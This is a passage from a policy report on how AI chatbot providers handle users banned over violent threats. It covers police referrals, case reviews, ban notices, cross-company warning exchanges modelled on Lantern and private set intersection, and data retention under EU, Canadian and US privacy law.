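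Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the man's messages, citing its internal policy, according to The American Prospect. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that this kept officers from judging for themselves how serious the threat was. A useful referral would include both sides of the relevant conversations, since a sentence that looks like a plan by itself can look like fiction when read with the prompt before it. The provider should also state what it doesn't know, such as whether the name on the account is real.

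These cases became public because of arrests, court records or a journalist's request for a police report. Referrals where an officer found nothing mostly never become public, so nobody can say how common needless visits are. Such visits can do serious harm, especially when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis. Innocent people may also lose a job or spend weeks in custody. Daviess mentions a ten-year-old whom police arrested because somebody mistook jokes for threats.

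People who fear being reported may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including those who would have accepted help. Partly for such reasons, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a Canadian policy paper from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, cautions against a reporting-first approach. It cites privacy and the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

### Who else could the provider tell?

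A parent can take away a teenager's weapon or find them a doctor, and knows far more about them than a reviewer does. OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts about bans over violence, and Bot Mutiny reported that the company is working on a similar notice for pauses. A reviewer should check that the parent is not the person in danger before sending a notice. Van Rootselaar killed her mother, and the Brazilian case concerned a father's alleged threats against his child.

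OpenAI's trusted contact feature for adults is designed to notify the contact when the user may need more support. That suits someone in despair better than someone planning an attack. The contact may also share the user's grievance or warn him. But a contact could still be useful when the danger isn't immediate. A sister who knows the user has been sleeping in his car, for example, could do more for him than a police officer.

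The threatened person has the most to gain from a warning. But a provider rarely has her address and can't protect her, and if it contacts the wrong woman of the same name, it reveals the user's private conversations to a stranger. Police can find the right person and check on her, as they did in Florida. If she has already written to the provider, as Doe did, a named member of staff could take her evidence, ask her to report anything new, and give the police her contact details with her permission.

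### When should the provider look again?

Reviewers who decide not to refer someone are relying on what they know that day. In 2013, a Denver student killed another student and himself after a threat assessment team had rated him a low-level risk. According to Daviess, the team had not considered all the available information, and its safety plan included too little follow-up. Daviess recommends reassessing even transient threats when new information arrives.

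For a provider, at least three events should reopen a case:

- Account linking suggests that the banned person has a new account.
- Someone outside the company, such as a victim, a relative or the police, reports the person.
- The person appeals, since a reviewer will then be reading the file anyway.

The reviewer should read the old and new records together, because two weak warnings can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would attack someone, and that a record like the one behind the ban is 100 times more common among attackers than among other people. If the new account contains an equally strong warning, either record alone would put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, but both together would put it at about 9%. The figure would be lower if the two records mostly repeated each other, for instance if the user made the same angry remark twice.

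Reading the records together can also lower the estimate of how dangerous someone is. A man who has found a new job and writes about it happily for a month is probably less dangerous than he seemed from his old file. Alathari and colleagues tell assessors to check whether a person's statements fit what he does and what others report, which is seldom possible from a single conversation.

Some cases produce no new event to prompt another review, so the provider should set a date for someone to recheck the most worrying ones, search for linked accounts and, if it made a referral, ask the police what happened.

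### What should the ban notice say?

The notice may be the last thing the provider tells the person. OpenAI's email to Doe's former boyfriend gave the category as "Mass Casualty Weapons", which told him little about what he had done. A better notice would state the rule in plain words, for example by saying that the company closed the account because of messages about hurting other people. It would also tell him that he may not open another account and explain how to appeal. It shouldn't quote the message that triggered the flag, because that would teach him what to avoid.

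The notice to the banned user should never reveal that a particular person complained, since that could put the complainant in danger. If the provider has contacted the police, it should check with them before sending anything, so that the user doesn't learn the police are involved before they have reached the person he threatened.

The provider should also offer help, but a general crisis line may not suit someone who is angry at other people rather than suicidal. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, connects users of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI with 1,600 helplines in 180 countries when the provider detects a risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. In April 2026 its founder, Elliot Taylor, said he wanted to do the same for people showing signs of violent extremism, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).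 The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human mental health services. It would be advised by the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in that city.

ThroughLine was testing the technology but had no release date. Taylor had not decided how to follow up with users or whether to alert the authorities about dangerous ones, and he wanted to avoid provoking anyone into violence. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that the result may depend on how good the follow-up is and how good the services people reach are.

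Taylor also warned that cutting people off can increase the danger: if a chatbot shuts down a conversation about a crisis, "no one knows that happened". His company sells the alternative, so he has an interest in the argument, but a provider could address the concern with little effort. It could put a link to a human service in the notice and keep that link working after the ban. The man who lost his job may not be an extremist, and a counsellor or an employment adviser might help him more than a deradicalisation programme.

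### The man with the grievance

Suppose a classifier flags a man's account on a Tuesday evening. A reviewer reads three weeks of his conversations and pauses the account that night. The man wrote that his manager ruined his life, and he asked when staff arrive and how to buy a gun. He also mentioned that he is staying with his sister and has a job interview on Friday.

The next morning a specialist finds a grievance, a target and an interest in a weapon, but no date and no sign that he has bought anything. The sister and the interview count in his favour. The specialist judges the threat credible but not imminent, so OpenAI closes the account without making a referral. The notice names the rule, explains how to appeal and offers a counselling service. The specialist adds him to the short list of people the company checks for in case they return, and schedules a review for two weeks later.

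Another reviewer could reasonably have called the police that morning. On the invented figures above, a referral is worthwhile if his chance of attacking is 1 in 100 but not if it is 1 in 1,000. No reviewer can reliably tell those apart from three weeks of chat. Asking for a welfare check would be a sensible compromise if the local police offer one and the provider knows where he lives.

On the eighth day, the system links a new account to the man through his laptop. He has used it to get help with a cover letter and to ask how long a background check for a gun takes. Plenty of people ask about both, but the reviewer now also has his old file open. That afternoon, the former manager writes to OpenAI to say that the man has twice been waiting in the car park.

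OpenAI calls the police at once. It sends them both sides of the relevant conversations from the two accounts, the manager's report and contact details, the billing name, and the city estimated from the IP address. It adds that the man's sister may also use the laptop, so the new messages could be hers. It also asks whether closing the second account that day would put the manager at risk. The officers want to reach the manager first, so OpenAI leaves the account open but blocks any help with weapons or the building, and has someone read new messages as they arrive. It closes the account two hours later, when the police call back.

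## Should AI companies warn one another about banned users?

After OpenAI closes his second account, the man with the grievance can move to Claude or Gemini. Staff at Anthropic and Google won't know about his former manager's report or the call to the police.

OpenAI could warn the other companies. Technology firms already warn one another about child abuse, terrorist videos and violent drivers, and the largest AI companies exchange information about attempts to copy their models. The best documented of these schemes is Lantern, which deals with the sexual exploitation of children.

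### How Lantern works

The Tech Coalition, an industry association that works on child safety, launched Lantern in 2023 with eight companies, including Discord, Google, Meta and Roblox. Lantern had 31 members by the end of 2025 and now has 35. OpenAI recently began taking part, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, a company that wants to join Lantern must show that it has staff who can investigate by hand, meets its legal duties to report abuse, and has a privacy policy that tells users how it shares their information. It then signs a legal agreement with the other members. Banks and payment firms can join too, but they only receive signals, according to the coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Police forces, governments, charities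 and researchers cannot join.

Most signals describe material, such as the hash of an abuse image, a link to a page that hosts one, or a code word that sellers use. Others describe behaviour, such as an adult repeatedly contacting children who don't know him, and may include his username or email address. In *Announcing Lantern*, the coalition's executive director, Sean Litton, wrote that signals "are not definitive proof of abuse" and described them as clues for further investigation.

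Suppose a streaming site finds an adult grooming children. It first applies its own rules to him and reports any crime to the authorities. Before it uploads a signal, a member of staff has to review the case, and the signal has to meet five conditions:

- The law permits the company to share it.
- The members' legal agreement covers it.
- It concerns a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation.
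- The company's public terms and privacy policy allow it.
- Sharing it is necessary and proportionate to the possible breach.

The company also labels the signal from a common list, so that other members know what kind of abuse it concerns. Each can then search its own service for the username or link. Members that find a match review it and act only if it breaks their own rules. Lantern does not close accounts automatically. Members can then report back on whether the signal was useful.

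In one case Twitch, a streaming site, shared signals about activity it had already reported. The signals led Meta to a man's Facebook account and to an Instagram account where he posed as a teenage girl. British police later arrested him. In another case, Roblox used signals from Meta to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned. A warning from one company can therefore help another notice that a banned person has come back.

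The Tech Coalition has added safeguards. Members must complete training and a compliance review every year, and in 2025 all did except one that joined in late December. When the suspected abuser is a child, members are meant to check the evidence more carefully and send the signal only to the company directly concerned. Signals also expire under a retention schedule. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, but the coalition did not say how many had expired and how many were mistakes.

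### What Lantern's numbers show

Lantern's members took 353,806 enforcement actions between 2023 and 2025, against 164,575 accounts, 163,112 links and 26,119 pieces of content. They took only 76,928 of these actions in 2025, although they shared almost half of all the signals that year.

One signal can lead to thousands of actions or to none, so yearly totals are hard to compare. During the pilot, MEGA, a file-storage company, shared some links with Meta, which then removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The totals also depend on what members choose to report. The 2025 figures come from 26 companies, so the real totals may be higher.

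The figures don't show how many people were behind the accounts or how many children the actions protected. The Tech Coalition doesn't publish how many signals pointed to innocent people or how many appeals succeeded. Its figures exclude actions by the company that uploaded the signal, but the receiving companies might have caught some of the accounts anyway. The coalition plans to start recording cases in which a signal matched an account that a company had already acted against.

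An exchange about violent users would consist almost entirely of information about accounts, the kind of signal that Lantern members share least. Of the 983,602 signals they shared in 2025, only 6,941 (0.7%) contained account information. The rest were links, hashes, keywords and prompts. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse a yearly decline in account information and is encouraging members to share several details about each offender, because a single detail often produces no match.

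### Other exchanges

Uber and Lyft announced in 2021 that they would share information about American drivers they had removed for the most serious sexual assaults, or for physical assaults that killed someone. HireRight, a background-check company, runs the list and matches the records. Drivers give their real names and licences when they sign up, so the list can identify them reliably. The evidence is often one passenger's complaint, so an entry on the list is more like a warning about violent talk than an image hash is. But the complaint concerns a past event, and the companies can compare it with the record of the trip.

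The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, keeps a database of hashes of terrorist videos, images and texts. Members can use the hashes to find copies of a propaganda video without sending one another the video. After a gunman livestreamed the Christchurch attack in 2019, the forum adopted a procedure for quickly sharing hashes of attackers' own footage. Civil liberties groups have complained that outsiders can't check whether the database includes lawful material, such as news reports.

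Companies also send one another tips informally. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a network of accounts from China that used ChatGPT to write comments on both sides of American political arguments. OpenAI banned the accounts after a lead from Meta. Such a tip can be as detailed as the sender likes, but it depends on one employee knowing whom to call, and nobody outside the two companies can check how they handled it.

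The closest thing to an information exchange among AI providers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information, which the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists as weaknesses in models, threats, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. "Threats" here means attempts to break into or manipulate the models, so a user who plans to attack his old workplace doesn't fit any of the three categories.

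In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation, the form of copying that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and others of in February. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. Fierce competitors can evidently share warnings when copying threatens their income. But this was easier than warning one another about dangerous users, since the suspects were companies with thousands of accounts, and a mistake would not label a private person a future killer.

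| Exchange | What companies pass on | Could it carry a warning about the man with the grievance? |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern | Links, hashes, code words and some account details | No |
| Uber and Lyft's list | Drivers removed for serious assaults | No |
| GIFCT | Hashes of terrorist material | No, because he has published nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model weaknesses, attacks on models, dangerous capabilities, model copying | No |
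| Individual tips | Whatever the sender chooses | Yes, if someone decides to send one |

No AI provider appears to have announced a system for warning other companies about users it thinks likely to attack someone, although staff may pass on cases privately. Public pressure has focused on other measures. On 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and gun violence. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and for referrals of serious threats. It mentions no request for the companies to warn one another.

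Lantern now covers some violent abuse. In August 2025 its members began to label signals about "sadistic online exploitation", in which abusers, some of them from violent extremist groups, force victims into cruel or degrading acts. By the end of the year they had shared 171 such signals, 66 of which included account information. The label applies only where the cruelty has a sexual component, so it would not cover a threat against a former employer.

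### Why violence is harder to share

When two companies hold the same known abuse image, its hash matches at both. Staff at the second company can check the file themselves, and possessing the image is a crime whatever the owner's intent. Even new images are fairly easy to check. OpenAI's new detection tool looks for images that nobody has catalogued. Reviewers at fal, one company that tested it, could settle each case by looking at the image, and they confirmed that 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags were new abuse material.

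A conversation about killing someone is much harder to judge. In its April statement on community safety, OpenAI noted that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts as well as dangerous ones. The company that banned the user could share the whole conversation, but that would show a competitor very private messages. If it shared only a name and a category of risk, the other company would have to trust a judgement it couldn't check.

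Those judgements are unreliable. OpenAI's staff disagreed about Van Rootselaar, and the company upheld its ban on Doe's former boyfriend one day and reversed it the next. Rijo reported that OpenAI relies on mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases. A smaller provider that receives a warning may have no such experts to reassess it.

Most people on the list would be harmless, as with referrals at a low threshold. Lantern's signals, by contrast, usually concern something a person has already done.

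Still, the main argument for an exchange is that some users' risk becomes clear only when companies combine their records. In the earlier example, a user's risk was about 1 in 1,000 given one worrying record and about 9% given two independent ones. If two companies each hold one of those records, both will place him below the referral threshold of about 1 in 300, and neither will call the police.

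An exchange would not obviously have helped in either of the court cases, because both users went back to ChatGPT.

### How to compare lists without sharing them

The simplest way for companies to warn one another would be to share a file of banned users' phone numbers and email addresses. Each company would then hold a list of supposedly dangerous people, including many who had never used its service. If the file leaked, employers and neighbours could search it.

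OpenAI could use a hashing formula to turn banned users' phone numbers into codes and share those codes with Google, which could apply the same formula to its own users' numbers and look for matches. Both companies would first have to write the numbers in the same format, because a single extra space produces a completely different code.

But a ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values. One good graphics card can hash more than a billion of them a second, so it can hash them all in under ten seconds and match every code to its number. A deliberately slow formula helps only a little. If each attempt took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every number, but 10,000 processors would need only 28 hours. Email addresses are harder to guess from scratch, but criminals can try the billions that have leaked from other companies.

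The members could mix a secret key into the formula. That would stop an outsider who stole the list, but not a member, since every member would need the key.

Private set intersection solves more of the problem by letting two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one common version, each company keeps its own secret number. It scrambles an entry by raising it to the power of that number, dividing the result by a large prime number and keeping only the remainder. If OpenAI scrambles an entry and Google then scrambles the result, it comes out the same as if Google had gone first.

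Real systems often use primes with more than 600 digits, but the prime 23 is enough to show the steps. Suppose OpenAI's secret number is 3 and Google's is 5. A hash turns the banned user's email address into 4, and the addresses of Google's two accounts into 4 and 9.

1. OpenAI scrambles its entry. 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. It sends Google the 18.
2. Google scrambles the 18 with its own secret number and gets 3.
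3. Google scrambles its two accounts, gets 12 and 8, and sends those to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI scrambles them again and returns 3 and 6, in the same order.
5. Google compares the results. Its first account matches, because both came out as 3, and its second doesn't.

| Entry | Starting number | After one company's secret | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's banned user | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Google's first account | 4 | 12 | 3 |
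| Google's second account | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Google learns which of its own users are on OpenAI's list and how long the list is. It can't recover the other entries by trying every phone number, because it would need OpenAI's secret number to scramble its guesses. OpenAI learns only how many accounts Google compared. At 10,000 entries a second, one processor would compare a billion accounts in about 28 hours. Google already uses a related method in its tool that warns people when their passwords have leaked.

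A dishonest member could still add every possible phone number to its own list and see which ones matched. A limit on list size would prevent this, since the list would have more entries than there are people in the world. A member that added one journalist's number out of curiosity would be harder to catch, so the exchange would need an auditor to check that entries belong to real accounts.

The technique protects people who aren't on both lists, but not someone whom OpenAI listed by mistake and who also has a Google account. It also misses anyone who signs up elsewhere with a new email address and phone number.

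### A possible design

The Frontier Model Forum advises keeping information exchanges narrow, because when the scope is vague, members are flooded with useless information and important warnings don't reach anyone responsible for them. An exchange about violence should be even narrower, since each entry could do lasting harm to the person reported.

A provider could list someone when one specialist judges that the person has made a credible threat against other people and writes down the reasons, and a second specialist agrees. The threat would not have to be imminent. The man with the grievance would qualify after his first ban. Van Rootselaar would have qualified if OpenAI's safety team found her threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege. Listing only people whom providers refer to the police would produce a smaller and better-founded list, with about 800 people a year from OpenAI at its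 recent rate. But the police can already ask other providers about those people, so the exchange would add the least in those cases.

If a provider has called the police about a banned user, it should warn other AI companies immediately. Otherwise it could wait two weeks, so that a user who appeals promptly, such as a novelist banned over her fiction, can explain before other companies hear about her.

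A neutral operator should run the exchange, as HireRight does for Uber and Lyft. Lantern runs on software that Meta, one of its members, developed and provides. That arrangement is weaker for companies that compete as directly as AI providers do.

If the man signs up for Claude with his old email address, Anthropic's system would record the match without showing it to staff, and would send his conversations to a reviewer at a somewhat lower level of concern than usual. A match should not close anyone's account or start secret reading of their chats. If he only wants help with a cover letter, nobody reads his chats. If a conversation does reach a reviewer, she first judges it without knowing about the match, so that OpenAI's opinion doesn't influence hers. Then she sees that OpenAI banned him, when, whether he threatened a person or a place, and whether the police know. If she is still worried,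 she can call a named specialist at OpenAI, who can tell her as much as she needs to decide on a referral.

Under this design, a careful user may never trigger a review. Showing every match to staff would catch more people, but it would also expose hundreds of harmless users for each dangerous one.

An entry on a shared list of banned users could expire after a year unless the provider has new evidence. People recover from crises, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers, so an old entry may flag the wrong person. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after her ban, so a six-month limit would have been too short. Even a year would have been too short for the man who killed two students at his former high school in 2017, because federal investigators had met him 21 months earlier. No expiry period would cover every case without keeping thousands of harmless people on the list for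 years.

In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. That makes sense because that company holds the evidence, but a wrong warning may already have influenced another company's decision. If OpenAI restores the man's account on appeal, the operator should tell every company that found a match, and each should delete the warning and reconsider anything it did because of the warning.

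The exchange also needs a rule to keep members from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Anthropic bans the man mainly because of OpenAI's warning and then uploads its own warning. Google might treat the two warnings as independent, although both rest on the same conversation. Members should upload only what they found on their own service, and should say if another company's warning prompted the search.

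### Blacklists, competition law and models that nobody controls

The most serious objection is that an exchange could become a blacklist. One reviewer's mistake could lock someone out of every major chatbot, which matters more as people come to need them for work. The Tech Coalition, which manages Lantern, faced a similar worry when it let banks join. It commissioned a human rights review from BSR, a consultancy, which started from the principle that people need financial services to enjoy other rights. Requiring each company to find a breach of its own policies and hiding the match from the reviewer at first both reduce the danger, but they don't remove it.

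Like referrals, an exchange may make people confide less. That is a reason to publish the criteria for listing someone and keep them strict, so that people who admit to a violent fantasy can see that the fantasy alone wouldn't put them on the list.

Competition law is a more manageable obstacle. If competing companies agreed to refuse the same customers, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. Sharing warnings is easier to defend if each company decides for itself whom to serve, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have already built legal arrangements for sharing information within antitrust law. These arrangements also restrict how recipients may use the information, which would matter here too, since a company could use a list of a competitor's customers to find sales leads. Small providers should be able to join on the same terms as large ones. The forum began by sharing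 among its six members but plans to try sharing with other AI companies, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Whether privacy law allows providers to share warnings about individuals at all depends on the country.

Fear of being sued may deter providers from joining a warning-sharing system more than competition law does. If a company received a warning and did nothing, survivors could argue that it knew of the danger, as they did with OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. The forum's May 2026 brief says that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear liability. But a provider that refuses to join so that it can later say it didn't know would be putting its own protection ahead of the safety of the person in danger. Lawmakers could help by giving some legal protection to companies that review warnings promptly and in good faith.

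An exchange also can't stop someone from running a downloadable, or "open-weight", model at home. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from such warnings. A strict exchange might even push a few people towards models that nobody monitors, but many people would find another well-known chatbot more convenient.

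Nobody has published figures on how many banned users move to another large provider, and that number largely determines whether an exchange is worth its risks. Two companies could count the banned users they have in common without identifying anyone. In a variation on private set intersection, OpenAI would shuffle Google's scrambled entries before returning them, so that Google could count the matches but not tell which accounts they were. If OpenAI compared its 5,000 most worrying banned users with Google's accounts and found 20 matches, the companies could settle for occasional tips between specialists. If it found 1,500, they would have a strong reason to go further, though they would first need to know how many of those people opened their Google accounts after the ban.

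## What personal data may a provider keep and share after a ban?

Nearly everything a provider can do after a ban depends on keeping information about a former user. To recognise the man with the grievance, OpenAI needs his email address, phone number and device details, and it needs his conversations to judge a second warning or explain a referral. But he may want all of this deleted. Anthropic lets banned users delete their closed accounts, and European, Canadian and Californian law all give people some power to have their data deleted.

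The law in all three places leaves room for a provider to keep what it needs to enforce the ban for a stated time and delete the rest. If OpenAI deleted everything, the ban would last only until the user signed up again. Keeping everything would mean holding something close to a private diary, along with the company's own guess that he might kill someone. The laws differ more on sharing the data with others.

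### European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the EU who use a chatbot, even if the company is American. Article 6 requires a provider to have a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. While the man has an account, the provider can rely largely on its contract with him. After the ban, the most natural ground is "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which requires the provider to weigh its purpose against his rights. The provider should easily be able to justify keeping a hashed email address to stop him from returning, but not two years of chats about cooking and his marriage.

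A banned user can ask for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, and the provider normally has a month to answer. It must delete any data it no longer needs for the purpose it collected them for. If the user objects under Article 21, the provider has to show compelling grounds that override the user's interests. Article 17(3) has exceptions, including for legal duties and for defending legal claims, but none for a company's own judgement that someone is dangerous. The provider therefore has to argue that it still needs the ban record, which gets harder with each year that the user does nothing alarming.

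Keeping conversations is harder to justify legally than keeping contact details. Many of the chats behind a ban for violence also cover depression, medication or religion, which Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection, so legitimate interests are not enough to justify keeping them. The provider could argue that it needs the chats to defend itself in court. That is believable for a user it nearly referred to the police, but not for every user it bans over an offensive joke.

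Under Article 10, a private company may handle data about criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it. A threat to kill can itself be a crime, so a note that the man threatened his manager may fall under this rule. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that the rule covers data about criminal proceedings even if the proceedings never establish guilt. It is less clear whether it covers a company's own suspicion when there has been no investigation. National rules also vary. In the Netherlands, an organisation generally needs a permit from the data protection authority to share a blacklist of suspected offenders with other companies.

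Reporting a banned user to the police is legally much easier than running a shared list of banned users. Under Recital 50, part of the GDPR's introductory text, telling the authorities about a possible crime or a threat to public security counts as a legitimate interest. The police also work under their own legal controls. A second AI company that received a warning would need its own legal ground for holding the user's data. Under Article 14, it would also normally have to tell the user within a month that it had the data, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of holding it.

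Article 22 limits decisions that a computer makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a chatbot account may be significant enough if the person needs it to earn a living. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is already an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's warning could count as a decision about the man if Google closed accounts more or less automatically in response to such warnings. Having a person at each company judge the case first reduces that risk.

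### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). British Columbia has its own Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). Canadian regulators have applied both to OpenAI.

Companies normally need consent to disclose personal information. *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, an article on Tumbler Ridge, points to an exception in section 7(3)(e) of PIPEDA, which lets a company give information to somebody who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company must then inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Section 18(1)(k) of the B.C. act similarly allows disclosure in "compelling circumstances" that affect anyone's health or safety, and the company must mail a notice to the last known address of the person whose information it disclosed.

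A letter of that kind could warn a man whom the police are about to visit. Section 7(3)(d) of PIPEDA also allows companies to report information to a government institution if they reasonably believe that it relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit, and it does not require them to notify the person. In June 2025 OpenAI could probably have relied on one of these exceptions to tell the police about Van Rootselaar, although a lawyer could have argued that a danger with no known date was not yet an emergency. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI based its decision not to tell them on its own threshold.

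The main Canadian findings on OpenAI came out on 6 May 2026. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026) gives the conclusions of the Alberta, federal, Quebec and B.C. regulators about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in its first years. The investigation concerned training data more than bans, but it also covered how long OpenAI kept users' information.

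OpenAI told the regulators that when a user deletes an account, it deletes the associated information within 30 days, with limited exceptions for fraud prevention, legal and similar purposes. A record of a ban for violence would presumably fall under one of these exceptions. OpenAI was still developing a formal retention and deletion policy while the regulators were gathering evidence, and they found that it had broken the federal, B.C. and Alberta rules. It has since adopted a policy and a schedule of retention periods for different kinds of customer data.

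The regulators cited Canadian guidance that companies should delete information they no longer need, but keep it long enough for people to see it, particularly after a decision about them. Under section 35(1) of British Columbia's act, a company that uses someone's information to make a decision directly affecting them must keep it for at least a year. A provider that banned a British Columbian and deleted the evidence a month later would therefore probably break the law. Quebec's regulator objected that OpenAI told users how long it kept their data only if they asked. It also wanted OpenAI to explain, when it collects data, every purpose it will use the data for, which would include enforcing bans.

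The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that the federal office considered the complaint conditionally resolved by OpenAI's changes, but B.C. and Alberta did not because their laws have stricter consent rules. OIPC BC, the B.C. commissioner's office, wrote that OpenAI would not comply with the provincial act even if it carried out every recommendation, because the act is "fundamentally incompatible" with how large language models work. A provider whose ban records comply with the B.C. act can therefore still violate it through its model. Commissioner Michael Harvey has asked the province to reform the act.

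A second B.C. investigation concerns Tumbler Ridge itself. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a Canadian Press story, Harvey's office asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, and the company did not comply. In June the office opened an investigation, and in September it ordered OpenAI to produce the information. The investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour, so its findings may include little about referrals.

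OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order, which the office announced on 27 October, according to OIPC BC's *Newsroom*. It wants the court to quash the investigation (Holliday, 2026, *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation*). Until a court decides, Canadians have no official account of what OpenAI kept about her after the ban.

### United States

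The United States has no general federal privacy law. The most relevant statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts when companies that carry or store messages may disclose them. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind.

The emergency exception in Section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider give the contents of messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to wait for a request, so the exception covers referrals. It doesn't cover disclosure to other companies or to the person in danger. The Act lets a provider give records other than contents, such as a name or an email address, to anyone outside government. If the Act applies to chatbots, OpenAI could send Google a scrambled version of the man's email address but not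 his conversations.

The phrase "without delay" may also help explain why OpenAI wanted a threat to be imminent before it called the police. A company that handed over private messages about a vague danger might have broken the law.

On 3 December 2026 Judge Corley, in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. The finding is narrow because it comes from one trial judge in a dispute about secrecy. Another court could decide otherwise after fuller argument. One difficulty for OpenAI is that ChatGPT users write to the company's own system, while an email company carries messages between other people.

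If other judges agree with Corley, providers will have more freedom to refer users who seem dangerous but not about to act. But users would lose the Act's usual requirement that police get a warrant before they can compel a company to hand over the contents of messages, and would have to rely on the Constitution for the same protection.

OpenAI also made what Corley called a "vague reference" to B.C. privacy law. She noted that in more than a month no B.C. body or individual had claimed a privacy interest in the logs, and that the province opposed sealing them. Niki Sharma, then B.C.'s attorney general, said OpenAI had earlier refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). These positions do not seem to be mainly a defence of users' privacy, since the company was also resisting the privacy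 commissioner.

State law fills some of the gap. Californians can ask large companies to delete their data, but section 1798.105 of the state's Civil Code lets a company keep what it reasonably needs for security, which the law defines to include people's physical safety. A record of a ban for violence fits that exception better than any on the GDPR's list. In Illinois, a company that collects face scans must destroy them once it has finished using them or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

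Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order lasted from May to September.

### What each measure costs in privacy

A post-ban measure intrudes more on privacy when it reveals more about each person or affects more people. Providers publish few retention periods, but Anthropic's 2025 policy was to keep conversations for up to two years if its systems flagged them as violations, and to keep the scores those systems gave them for up to seven years. The periods in the table are suggestions for users banned for violence.

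| Measure | What the provider keeps | Whose data | Suggested period | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban list | Hashed email address and phone number, date, reason | Banned users | Two years, then a review | That a company thought this person dangerous |
| Device record | Device and browser details, IP addresses | All users, because new accounts need checking against old ones | One year for banned users | Where and how the person goes online, and perhaps who shares the laptop |
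| Identity document | Photo, full name, date of birth, document number | Everyone who signs up, or only those a first check flags | A few days, then only the result | Enough to impersonate the person |
| Stored chats | The conversations that the reviewer relied on | Banned users | One to two years, or until a police or court case ends | Health, grievances, fantasies and the names of other people |
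| Shared signal | Hashed contact detail, date, type of threat | Banned users who meet the criteria for sharing | One year | The same as the ban list, but at several companies |

The ban list reveals a damaging fact about a small number of people. Device records reveal little about each person, and providers already collect them from everybody, so a ban only means keeping a few people's records for longer. Stored chats are the most intimate of the three, and either hackers or a lawsuit can make them public. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs themselves asked Corley to redact what they called "potential minor sexual content" from the logs, and she declined.

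Deleting chats early can also harm victims. Doe needed her former boyfriend's logs to ask the courts for protection, and he could have destroyed that evidence if deleting his account had deleted everything. A provider should therefore be able to refuse part of a deletion request when someone has reported that the user is a danger to them.

Shared signals are the hardest to take back, because copies may remain after the original is deleted. The Tech Coalition reported that Lantern members withdrew only 453 pieces of account information in 2025, far fewer than they shared. When a member removes a signal, the coalition keeps only its type and removal date, which is a good rule for any exchange.

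### Identity checks

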